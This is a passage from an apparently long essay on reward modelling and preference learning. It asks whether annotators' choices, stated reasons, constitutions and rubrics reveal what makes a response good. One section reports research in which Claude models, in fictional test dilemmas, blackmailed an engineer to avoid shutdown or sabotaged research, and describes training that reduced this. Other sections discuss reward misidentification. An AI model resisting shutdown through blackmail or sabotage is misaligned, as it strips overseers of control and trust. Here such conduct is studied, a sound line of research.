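Dietrich and List accept that several explanations can fit the same choices. They suggest preferring simple explanations, asking which properties make a difference, and looking at evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. Simplicity doesn't help with the cups, because colour is as simple as taste, but someone can test which property makes a difference by pouring the coffee into a blue cup and seeing whether you still choose it. On their formal definition, choices reveal that a property motivates someone if adding it to one of two options, or removing it,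 can change which option they choose.

Even a complete record of choices may not show how a person thinks. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Coco, picks a fruit at random unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, in which case he takes the largest. Perhaps the smell of chocolate makes him care about size. Or perhaps he always cares about the same things, including having a large fruit when chocolate is present. Both explanations fit his choices from every possible basket. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation in which a person's motivating properties change with the situation, there is another that fits equally well and keeps them fixed.

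Schwarz also points out that some reasons aren't properties of the options or their outcomes. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but it falls whether you carry one or not. Likewise, the fact that heat doesn't destroy the toxin is a reason to choose the short answer about the rice, but it is a fact about bacteria, not about either answer. A reward model that reads only the answers must have learned something about food to respond to this reason.

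### Crossing accuracy with length

Suppose that every response annotators choose is accurate and long, and every response they reject is inaccurate and short. A developer fits a simple reward model to these comparisons:

*r* = *a* × accurate + *l* × long

Here "accurate" is 1 if the response is accurate and 0 otherwise, and "long" works the same way. In every comparison, the chosen response scores *a* + *l* higher than the rejected one. A model that weighs only accuracy, with *a* = 2 and *l* = 0, therefore fits exactly as well as one that weighs only length, with *a* = 0 and *l* = 2. So does a model with *a* = 5 and *l* = −3, which penalises length. More comparisons of the same kind won't show how to divide the total between the two features.

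In the rice question, the accurate answer is short and the inaccurate one is long, so accuracy and length favor different answers. The short answer's score minus the long answer's is *a* − *l*. The model that weighs only accuracy predicts that 88% of annotators will choose the short answer, while the model that weighs only length predicts 12%, so the annotators' choices can now distinguish the two models.

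Real annotators will probably fall in between. If they choose accurate, long responses over inaccurate, short ones 88% of the time, *a* + *l* is about 2. If 73% choose the short answer about the rice, *a* − *l* is about 1. Solving the two equations gives *a* = 1.5 and *l* = 0.5, so accuracy counts three times as much as length. This assumes the weights are the same for rice as for everything else.

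It also assumes that annotators can tell which answer is accurate. If they know nothing about the toxin and choose the long answer because it seems accurate, the model will attribute their choice to length. To separate accuracy from apparent accuracy, the developer needs a comparison in which the less accurate answer seems more accurate, and an annotator who can tell that it isn't.

Each kind of comparison supplies one equation, so the developer needs at least as many kinds as there are weights to estimate. If each feature has one fixed weight, ten features require ten kinds of comparison. But features often interact. A confident tone improves a correct answer and makes a wrong one more dangerous, so the weight of confidence depends on accuracy. The developer can add a separate weight for being confident and accurate together. With *n* features, there are 2ⁿ possible bundles. If each bundle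 can have its own value, the developer needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 kinds of comparison to place them all on one scale, because comparisons determine only differences in value.

| Number of features | Fixed weights only | With interactions between two features | With all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 23 | 23 | 276 | 8,388,607 |

Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe Anthropic's data, so the last row is plausible. These are minimum numbers of *kinds* of comparison, and the developer needs many choices of each kind to estimate how often annotators choose one response over the other. A developer can use fewer kinds by assuming that most features and interactions don't matter. This assumption about annotators' reasons is often sensible, but it doesn't come from the comparisons.

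Dietrich and List's two axioms allow interactions of this kind. Their paper on where preferences come from rules out such interactions only by adding a stronger axiom, under which a property that becomes motivating never changes the preference between two options that both have it or both lack it.

Some crossed comparisons are also impossible to write. A two-sentence response can't describe the history of every country in Africa, so a developer can't find out whether annotators would like a response that short and that comprehensive.

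Annotators may also think about different features in different comparisons. Dietrich and List imagine a car buyer choosing between a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. The buyer puts speed before size, size before the environment, and the environment before speed. If the buyer considers only the features on which the two cars in each comparison differ, the buyer prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, the hybrid to the Hummer, and the Hummer to the Beetle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, although the same buyer ranks the cars consistently when considering all three features at once.

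*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that strong correlations between features can ruin a reward model's performance on new kinds of data. It calls the "gold standard" a randomised experiment, which assigns prompts and responses at random to members of a representative population. It also recommends that developers collect comparisons in which they have systematically controlled the features.

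### Preferences and mistakes

Even if a developer collected every useful comparison and could predict exactly what an annotator would choose, this wouldn't reveal what the annotator wants, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They model a person as having a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

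For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Take an annotator who always chooses the true answer. They might:

- want true answers and be good at choosing them
- want false answers and choose the wrong one every time
- want nothing, and click as they do out of habit
- want only to make exactly the clicks they make, and succeed

All four explanations predict every click, but an AI system that tried to give this annotator what they want would behave very differently under each. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the annotator's behaviour.

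Most people would dismiss the last three explanations as silly, but a preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to exclude at least two of them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate the annotator's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanation that the annotator wants nothing adds very little to that program, so it is about as simple as possible. The explanation that the annotator wants false answers is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is only slightly more complex than the sensible one.

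Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation of a real person's behavior is much longer than the silly ones because it has to include all of that person's biases. In one experiment they cite, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

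This part of the argument is less convincing, and they offer it as a conjecture. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If people really do have goals and biases, a program that includes them might well be shorter than one that doesn't. The minus signs are a harder problem. Simplicity could favour wanting true answers over wanting false ones only by a few characters of code, and nobody's confidence that annotators want the truth depends on that difference.

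Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what they are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Ordinary reward modeling relies on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that annotators usually choose the response they favour and that their mistakes are random. This rules out annotators who always choose what they don't want. But if most annotators share the belief that reheating makes rice safe, the model treats their mistake as a preference for the long answer. A different model could represent them as wanting safe advice but holding a false belief. Both models would predict the same choices, but the first supports giving users the long answer, while the second supports giving them the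 short one.

### Partial solutions

One solution is to learn how people err from cases where what they want is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples paired with the true rewards. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method does as well as the evidence allows. In simulated robotics tasks, it came close to this limit even when the demonstrations were very poor. People must behave the same way during training and in later use, but nobody has to describe how they behave.

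A developer could apply this idea to annotators by testing them on questions that food scientists can answer. If the annotators tend to miss errors about toxins, the developer could give their choices less weight on similar questions. This should work well for facts, but it is much harder for questions about how much kindness is worth in a response, because the developer would need an answer key to those questions.

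Another approach estimates preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that decide how much to contribute over several rounds of a game. Its statistical model allows for imprecise decisions, repetition of earlier choices, short-sighted planning and occasional lapses. It then finds the combinations of preferences and errors that best explain the contributions, given prior assumptions about which combinations are likely. This represents the uncertainty more accurately than assuming one fixed pattern of error, but an error the model leaves out will still look like a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose behaviour changes because they are still learning, and makes weaker assumptions than models that treat errors as random deviations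 from the best choice.

Wrong assumptions about error can seriously distort the inferred rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong rewards, and a later result that, in some settings, tiny errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model can fit people's choices perfectly and still get their rewards wrong, in which case it may also mispredict what they would do in different circumstances.

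Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The user sees a success as a success with probability *u*, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore appears to succeed with probability

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

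Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user recognizes every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the options appear to succeed 90% and 70% of the time. The user will therefore make the same choices as someone who judges every outcome correctly and whose options actually succeed 90% and 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell which user is which, however long they watch.

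With *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, the user sees every success as a failure and every failure as a success. The options appear to succeed 20% and 60% of the time, so the user tends to choose the worse one. This is a concrete version of Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who always chooses what they don't want.

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which users discount failures of an option they already believe in. They prove that such a user has some chance of choosing a worse option forever. But an observer who can intervene may be able to detect the bias by making the favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough beforehand will probably stick with it. The observer can make the test as accurate as they like with a finite number of failures.

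The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes. For example, a user who misses some successes but recognizes every failure sees the forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone, without any intervention, could reveal confirmation bias.

A developer could use this idea without making anything fail, by telling the annotators about the toxin and asking them to compare the two answers about the rice again. Annotators who switch to the short answer probably made a mistake the first time. This seems like good evidence, but it depends on another normative assumption, that people's choices better reveal what they want when they know more.

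### Whether the reasons are good ones

Suppose the developer knows that annotators give accuracy a weight of 1.5, length 0.5 and flattery 0.4. The developer then knows what influenced their choices, but not whether flattery is a good reason to prefer a response.

Knowing people's motivating reasons isn't enough to show which reasons are good. Another group of annotators might give flattery a weight of −0.4, and the developer could learn this just as accurately. Unless what counts as a good reason varies from group to group, at least one group is wrong about flattery, and the weights don't show which one.

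Dietrich and List's theory can describe normative reasons as well as motivating ones. To describe what someone ought to prefer, a theorist replaces the properties that motivate the person with those that should, and allows only acceptable ways of weighing these properties.

But the theorist has to choose those properties and weights. In Dietrich and List's examples, three different theories fit the framework equally well. A theory of self-interest counts only what affects the person choosing, a utilitarian theory adds up everyone's welfare, and a theory based on the philosopher John Rawls's work looks at the resources of the worst-off.

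A developer who accepts an informed-preference account could run more comparisons under better conditions and treat the features that still influenced people's choices as good reasons. If annotators still preferred flattering responses, the developer would have to decide whether to accept flattery as a good reason or conclude that the annotators hadn't thought hard enough.

In practice, developers use their own views about good reasons even when they are only trying to find out what moved people. They treat the choice of the long answer as a mistake rather than a taste for false advice because they assume that people want the truth about food poisoning. This seems obvious partly because food poisoning is worth avoiding. The assumption is surely right, but similar ones could mislead developers on controversial questions. A developer who dislikes hedging may classify a preference for cautious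 answers as a bias, and then find that annotators' "real" preferences match the developer's own.

### From reasons to value

On a buck-passing account of value, one response is better than another when there is stronger reason to prefer it. If the developer also knew which features were good reasons and how much each should weigh, there would be little left to explain about which response is better. The developer would still need to know all the reasons, since one missing fact, such as an allergy, could change which response is better, and to exclude reasons of the wrong kind, such as a bonus for choosing a particular answer.

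Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction account would reject this inference, because a fully informed user might still want something else. The weighing relation can't settle this dispute. Dietrich and List allow it to represent either a person's judgments about which combinations of properties are better or only their dispositions to prefer some combinations to others, and the theorems are the same in both cases.

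### Tracking value without identifying reasons

A developer may not need to make all three inferences. Someone could learn to gather mushrooms by watching which ones an expert picks. The expert leaves some behind because they are poisonous, but the learner may know only that they look like ones the expert left before. If the expert is reliable and the learner can tell the mushrooms apart, the learner will pick edible ones without knowing anything about poison.

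A reward model could learn to track value in the same way. Suppose annotators notice the features that give reasons to prefer a response, weigh them about right and make only random mistakes. They will choose a response more often when the reasons for it are stronger. If their choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores will measure how much stronger the reasons are for one than for the other. The score could therefore track value as a buck-passer understands it, even if nothing in the network represents truth or kindness as a reason.

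Treating choices as judgments about which response is better also avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They want to know what a person wants so that a machine can pursue it better than the person does. A developer who only wants annotators' judgments doesn't need to know what they want for themselves. Mostly correct judgments are enough, and the developer can check some of them against questions with known answers.

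I think this is the best argument for treating reward scores as measures of value, and it may well be correct for many everyday prompts. But the learner needs more than a reliable expert. If all the poisonous mushrooms in the expert's wood happen to be red, the learner may avoid red mushrooms and then pick a deadly white one elsewhere. Reliable annotators can similarly produce comparisons in which the more accurate response is always the longer one. A reward model that scores only length will rank all those responses correctly, but a system trained against it will learn to write long responses whether or not they are accurate.

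*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports this kind of failure. Reward models were more likely to learn the wrong thing when irrelevant features varied with the relevant ones, when the stated preferences contained errors, or when information was missing. Systems trained against these models moved away from the training examples and got high predicted rewards but low true ones.

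The developer can repair some of this damage by asking annotators to compare the new responses. If the system has started to write long, inaccurate answers, annotators who recognize the errors will choose short, accurate ones instead. Those choices supply the crossed comparisons that the original data lacked. But if annotators can't recognize the errors, another round of comparisons will train the reward model to score the long answers even further above the short ones.

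The developer could distinguish annotators who recognize errors from those who just like short answers by running further comparisons that vary correctness and length independently, or by asking annotators why they chose as they did.

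## Training on stated reasons and principles

Some datasets already include annotators' explanations. For the preference comparisons in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, annotators also wrote a few sentences about why they preferred one response. Other developers start from written principles and use few human comparisons or none. Both approaches seem closer to the buck-passing account because they include reasons and not just choices.

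Whether they are closer depends on what the developer does when a reason and a choice conflict. Suppose most annotators choose the long answer about the rice, but one chooses the short answer and writes that heat doesn't destroy the toxin. The choices are still the standard of value if the developer discards this explanation because it fails to predict what most annotators chose, but they are only evidence of it if the explanation can overrule them.

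### Inferring principles from choices

In 2025, Arduin Findeis and colleagues published Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for compressing a set of comparisons into a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model suggests principles that could explain each comparison, such as "prefer the more detailed response". The method groups similar suggestions, picks one from each group, and has a language model apply each chosen principle to the comparisons. The principles that best predict the annotators' choices go into the constitution.

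The language model has to guess at the annotators' reasons, since several reasons could explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response politely asks the user to rephrase this in English. The other is longer, picks out the two nonsense words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer one, explaining that the first was "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive. Without this explanation about tone, the choice would suggest a liking for detail, and a developer who read it that way might train a system to give confused users longer replies that are just as dismissive.

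Bell and colleagues propose a method called Grounded Constitutional AI, which takes half of its principles from explanations like this one. A language model rewrites each explanation as one or more general principles, and the method groups similar principles and summarizes the most typical ones in each group. It then scores each summary by how well it predicts the annotators' choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

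The added 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. For example, a principle about clear structure that is relevant to 300 comparisons and right in 70% of them scores 210/309, or 0.68. A principle against false reassurance about food poisoning that is relevant to three comparisons and right every time scores only 3/12, or 0.25. If most annotators had chosen the reassuring answer, this principle would score even lower. An annotator's explanation can therefore suggest a principle for this half of the constitution, but the principle is kept only if it predicts enough choices.

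The other half comes from PRISM, a survey in which people described how AI should behave before they talked to the study's chatbots. One participant wanted AI to be friendly and uplifting, to avoid unethical responses and to remember what they liked. Statements like this cover problems that annotators rarely encounter. Someone comparing two responses from a model that never insults people has little reason to write that AI shouldn't insult people. The method can't test these statements against choices, so it keeps the principles from groups whose members are most alike, using that similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

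### Comparing two constitutions

Bell and colleagues used each method to produce a ten-principle constitution and showed both to 51 people. Participants said which they preferred for themselves and for governing AI in the United States. They also rated each constitution on three qualities, so a tie in the last three rows means equal ratings.

| Question | Grounded constitution ahead | Inferred constitution ahead | Tie |
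|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptability to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

About 80% preferred the grounded constitution for both uses. The inferred constitution is almost entirely about how to write an answer, with principles such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration." None of its ten principles mentions truth or harm. Under the grounded constitution, the AI should be accurate and impartial and avoid giving anyone false or harmful information. People said they valued safety, ethics or fairness in 70 explanations, all of them for choosing the grounded constitution. Those who preferred the inferred constitution mostly expected it to produce more direct answers or found it easier to read.

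It is less clear how much the annotators' written reasons contributed, because the grounded method adds both these reasons and general statements of values, and Bell and colleagues did not test either alone. The general statements seem more likely to explain the focus on ethics. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%, respectively. The written reasons may have mattered more for accuracy. Accuracy was the reason participants gave most often for their preference, and about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 explanations mention it. The inferred method used the same comparisons without the explanations, and its constitution included no principle about accuracy.

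The grounded constitution's advantage disappeared when another 50 people judged the principles one at a time. They were about equally happy with both sets, for themselves and for governing AI. The inferred principles had slightly higher average scores on all nine questions, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation may be that hardly anyone objects to clear paragraphs. Average agreement was around 4.5 out of 5 for both sets, and people can notice that a constitution doesn't mention harm only when they see the whole list.

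The choice of constitution also affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on each constitution, and gave them 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the responses from the model with the grounded constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of those from the other model. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

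### Reward models that write critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one, instead of just outputting a number. Developers usually train it by rewarding verdicts that match the annotators' choices, regardless of what is in the critique. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the model can often reach the right one for a bad reason.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with human ones. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for judging responses. In one case, a model called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better structured one. The human critic had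 preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. In mathematics, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues therefore also reward critiques that match the human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini picks out the main points in both critiques and measures how much they overlap. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is:

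- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critiques don't overlap enough
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and they do

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique matters. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, this comparison correctly classified critiques as sound or flawed 86% of the time. When GPT-5 mini judged critiques without a human critique for comparison, it was right only 49% of the time. Models trained with the extra reward also judged new pairs of responses better than models trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train another model to estimate the reward for examples without them.

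In this method, the reward model writes reasons for its choice, and another AI model checks whether they match a person's critique. But the reward depends first on whether the reward model chose the same answer as the annotator. If the annotator chose the long answer about the rice, a reward model that chose the short one would get no reward, even if it explained the toxin. If the annotator chose the short answer for its brevity, a critique that praised brevity would get a higher reward than one that explained the toxin.

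### Rubrics

With a rubric, the reasons come first. Its writer can give each requirement a number of points, and a grader, usually a language model, checks which ones a response meets. In a simple version, the score is

score = points earned / points available

A rubric for the rice question might give 10 points for telling the user to throw the rice away, 5 for explaining that heat doesn't destroy the toxin, and 2 for a friendly tone. The short answer would earn 15 of the 17 points, and the long answer 2. Nobody has to prefer either answer to produce these scores, and a grader who had never heard of the toxin could still apply the rubric correctly.

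Rubric scoring is much closer to the buck-passing account, because the rubric lists the features that count in a response's favour and how much each one counts. Both the list and the weights can still be wrong. If the writer added eight more style requirements, worth 2 points each, and only the long answer met them, the long answer would win by 18 points to 15.

The quality of a rubric therefore depends on who writes it. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write the criteria and a language model do the grading, then compared the model's decisions with physicians' own. The comparison shows whether the model applies the criteria as a physician would, but not whether the criteria are right, so OpenAI has to rely on the physicians' expertise for that. A language model can write rubrics much more cheaply, but someone still has to judge whether they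 are any good. A developer who does this by adjusting the points until the scores match annotators' choices is again using those choices as the standard.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that written principles are too loose to guide an AI system reliably. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the system should provide them, refuse, or explain the concepts and leave the student to do the exam. Principles collected from the public may also contain slogans such as "Family Values", which can express a considered view about raising children or just loyalty to a political side.

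Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. They describe four kinds of restriction. A model could accept only values that are part of living well, which would include friendship but exclude getting rich as a means to something else. It could require a value to come from a real practice or a moral difficulty someone has faced. It could require a value or rule to serve its purpose, for example by being one that people can justify to one another. Or it could require a new value to improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission.

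The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. In one of their cases, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

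Participants supply the reasons, with a good deal of help from the AI interviewer, and other participants check them. Participants also judge which value is wiser, which is much closer to judging merit than saying which response they like. But the method's designers decided what counts as a value. Someone who says abortion is wrong because God forbids it is stating a conviction rather than a slogan, and might feel that the interview replaced it with something milder.

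Edelman and colleagues could reply that no method avoids such decisions. They point out that a researcher using people's preferences to find out whether they value integrity has to know which choices to ask about, such as those between telling the truth and being kind. That seems right, and it is a good reason for developers to be open about their theory of value, but it doesn't show that this particular theory is correct. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

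### Teaching Claude why

The best evidence that explanations improve training comes from a project in which an AI system wrote the explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, engineers plan to shut down an AI system, which has a chance to blackmail one of them. In others, the system can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

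| Additional training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which Claude resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers first had Claude respond to dilemmas much like those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these helped only a little. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's RLHF preference model, a reward model, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe its scores were a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in such situations.

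The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to think carefully about the role of AI. With these instructions, Claude tended to discuss the ethics of the situation as well as do the right thing. The researchers removed the instructions and trained on the responses, which reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

The advice data are quite different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a user might be able to achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. Training on responses without this rewriting gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%. The model trained on the advice data also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those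 in the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment.

The fall from 15% to 3% is a good reason to think that explanations matter, since Claude behaved well in both sets of transcripts. But the extra instructions may have changed more than the explanations, such as how cautious Claude was or which acceptable action it chose. Rewriting the advice could also have improved Claude's recommendations as well as its reasons. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

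A related experiment gives some support to the idea that examples alone do not determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers wanted them to have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents were different.

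Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging, according to Lindsey (2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This partly agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on examples close to the test did little for behaviour elsewhere. But they also reported that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Lindsey was writing seven months later, so teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour apparently helps but doesn't solve the problem.

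In the advice data, Claude wrote the reasons and checked them against a constitution written by Anthropic. No annotator's choice between two responses could overrule that constitution, so the implicit standard of value was Anthropic's considered view of how Claude should behave. The method's success doesn't show that this view is correct. If training on different documents can give models different values, a developer with worse principles could presumably teach those too.

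### Reasons made up afterwards

Another problem with human explanations is that people often don't know why they made a choice. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

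In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected. People noticed only about a quarter of these switches, and some explained their "choice" by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

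An annotator might similarly choose the long answer about the rice for its compliments and explain that it was thorough and supportive. Annotators who must explain every choice have to write something, and the task's instructions may suggest what. One of the HelpSteer2 explanations that Bell and colleagues quote is organized under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity". Bell and colleagues are therefore optimistic when, at one point, they treat such explanations as the annotators' "true underlying reasoning", although they claim only that the explanations bring their method closer to it. The explanation of the flurk choice is more convincing than most, because the annotator points to a particular phrase they found rude.

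For a theory of value, it may not matter whether an annotator's stated reason was the real reason for their choice. Someone who chose the short answer to save time might explain afterwards that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin. That isn't why they chose it, but it is still an excellent reason to prefer the short answer. The explanation would help a developer learn what makes the answer good, even though it would mislead one trying to predict annotators' choices. Asking for reasons may also remove some influences that people wouldn't defend. Hardly anyone would write that they chose a response because it flattered the user, so their explanations are unlikely to produce a principle in favour of flattery.

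This reply works well when someone can check the stated reason, as a food scientist can in the rice example. It works less well when the annotator's endorsement is the only support for the reason. Annotators can easily describe flattery as "warmth", and the choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely endorse reasons for an option they rejected a minute earlier. More careful questioning may help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but had an interviewer first help participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Most then noticed the switch. Few labelling projects could afford to interview annotators like this about every comparison.

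### Principles that people vote for

Bell and colleagues want the people affected to discuss and ratify the constitution their method produces before a developer uses it. The people whose statements went into it never saw the final principles, so the method's scores don't show that anyone supports those principles.

This could look like a return to preferences, with people now choosing between principles instead of responses. Even the survey's result on moral grounding is a count of people's ratings, though it sounds like a fact about the constitutions.

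Preferences between principles have some advantages. Someone deciding whether chatbots should flatter people isn't being flattered at the time, and they have to think about other users as well as themselves. An informed-preference theorist could reasonably give these preferences more weight than a quick choice between two responses. But people voting on a general principle may not see what it implies. Most would probably support both "be kind" and "be accurate", which doesn't settle how much kindness should count in the answer about the rice.

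Suppose most voters endorse the principle that a chatbot should always reassure worried users. If principles are good because people prefer them, this one is good, and it favours the long answer about the rice. If the vote is instead evidence about which principles are good, the voters could be mistaken, perhaps because nobody mentioned food poisoning. Moral Graph Elicitation's question about which value is wiser fits the second view, because people can be wrong about what is wise.

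Bell and colleagues' case for ratification fits better with the idea that people should have a say in rules that affect them. The vote could then bind the developer without making the principle about reassurance a good one, as with annotators whose choices have authority.

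## What would count as evidence

A developer can learn how correctness and length each affect a reward score by varying them independently. What the developer can infer about value from the result depends on how the score would behave if it tracked value and how it would behave if it tracked something else. The score might track what people like on a first reading, what they would prefer if they were well informed, or the features of a response that give reasons to prefer it.

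### What each reading predicts

Suppose the developer corrects the error in the long answer about the rice but keeps the compliments. The score should rise if it tracks informed preference or reasons, but barely move if it tracks only liking, because most annotators never noticed the error.

A more demanding test is to score the same answers after changing the question so that the user put the rice in the fridge soon after cooking it. "Reheat it until it is steaming hot" would then be good advice, and "throw it away" would waste food. If the scores depend on reasons, the reheating answer should score higher than the other for refrigerated rice and lower for rice left on the counter. If they depend on a reassuring tone, it will score higher in both cases.

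The informed-preference and reasons accounts predict the same results in these tests. They differ on cases like the user who knows about the toxin and still wants the compliments. Reward scores can't show whether that wish determines which answer is better, so someone has to make that judgment.

| Observation | What it would favour | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The score follows correctness when length and tone point the other way | Informed preference or reasons, over mere liking | That correctness gets the right weight, or that untested surface features have no effect |
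| The score stays the same when only formatting or wording changes | Informed preference or reasons, over mere liking | That the change really was irrelevant |
| In new conflicts between values, the score ranks responses as people do after careful thought | Informed preference or reasons, over mere liking | That those people weigh the values correctly |
| The score predicts people's first choices better than their choices after they learn the facts and reflect | Mere liking | That the later choices are better on matters other than fact |
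| The score predicts the later choices better | Informed preference, and perhaps reasons | That informed people prefer what is good |
| The score sides with experts where they disagree with annotators | Reasons, if the experts' stated reasons are sound | That the reward model responds to those reasons |
| Suppressing an internal feature that represents accuracy makes false answers score as well as true ones | Sensitivity to accuracy | That accuracy is a reason to prefer a response |

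Researchers can learn which features of a response affect its score by altering the response or examining the network's internals. These findings are evidence about value only if someone has already judged which of those features give reasons to prefer a response. Expert opinion and people's reconsidered preferences can inform that judgment, but they are evidence about people rather than about the reward model.

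### Tests on reward models

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of changes that shouldn't matter. A developer rewrites the preferred response with neutral formatting, length or tone, keeping the content the same, and then checks how much its lead over the rejected response has changed. For example, removing the bold type from the short answer about the rice might reduce its lead from 1.2 points to 0.9, a change of 0.3. If the lead fell to −0.2, the preference would have flipped.

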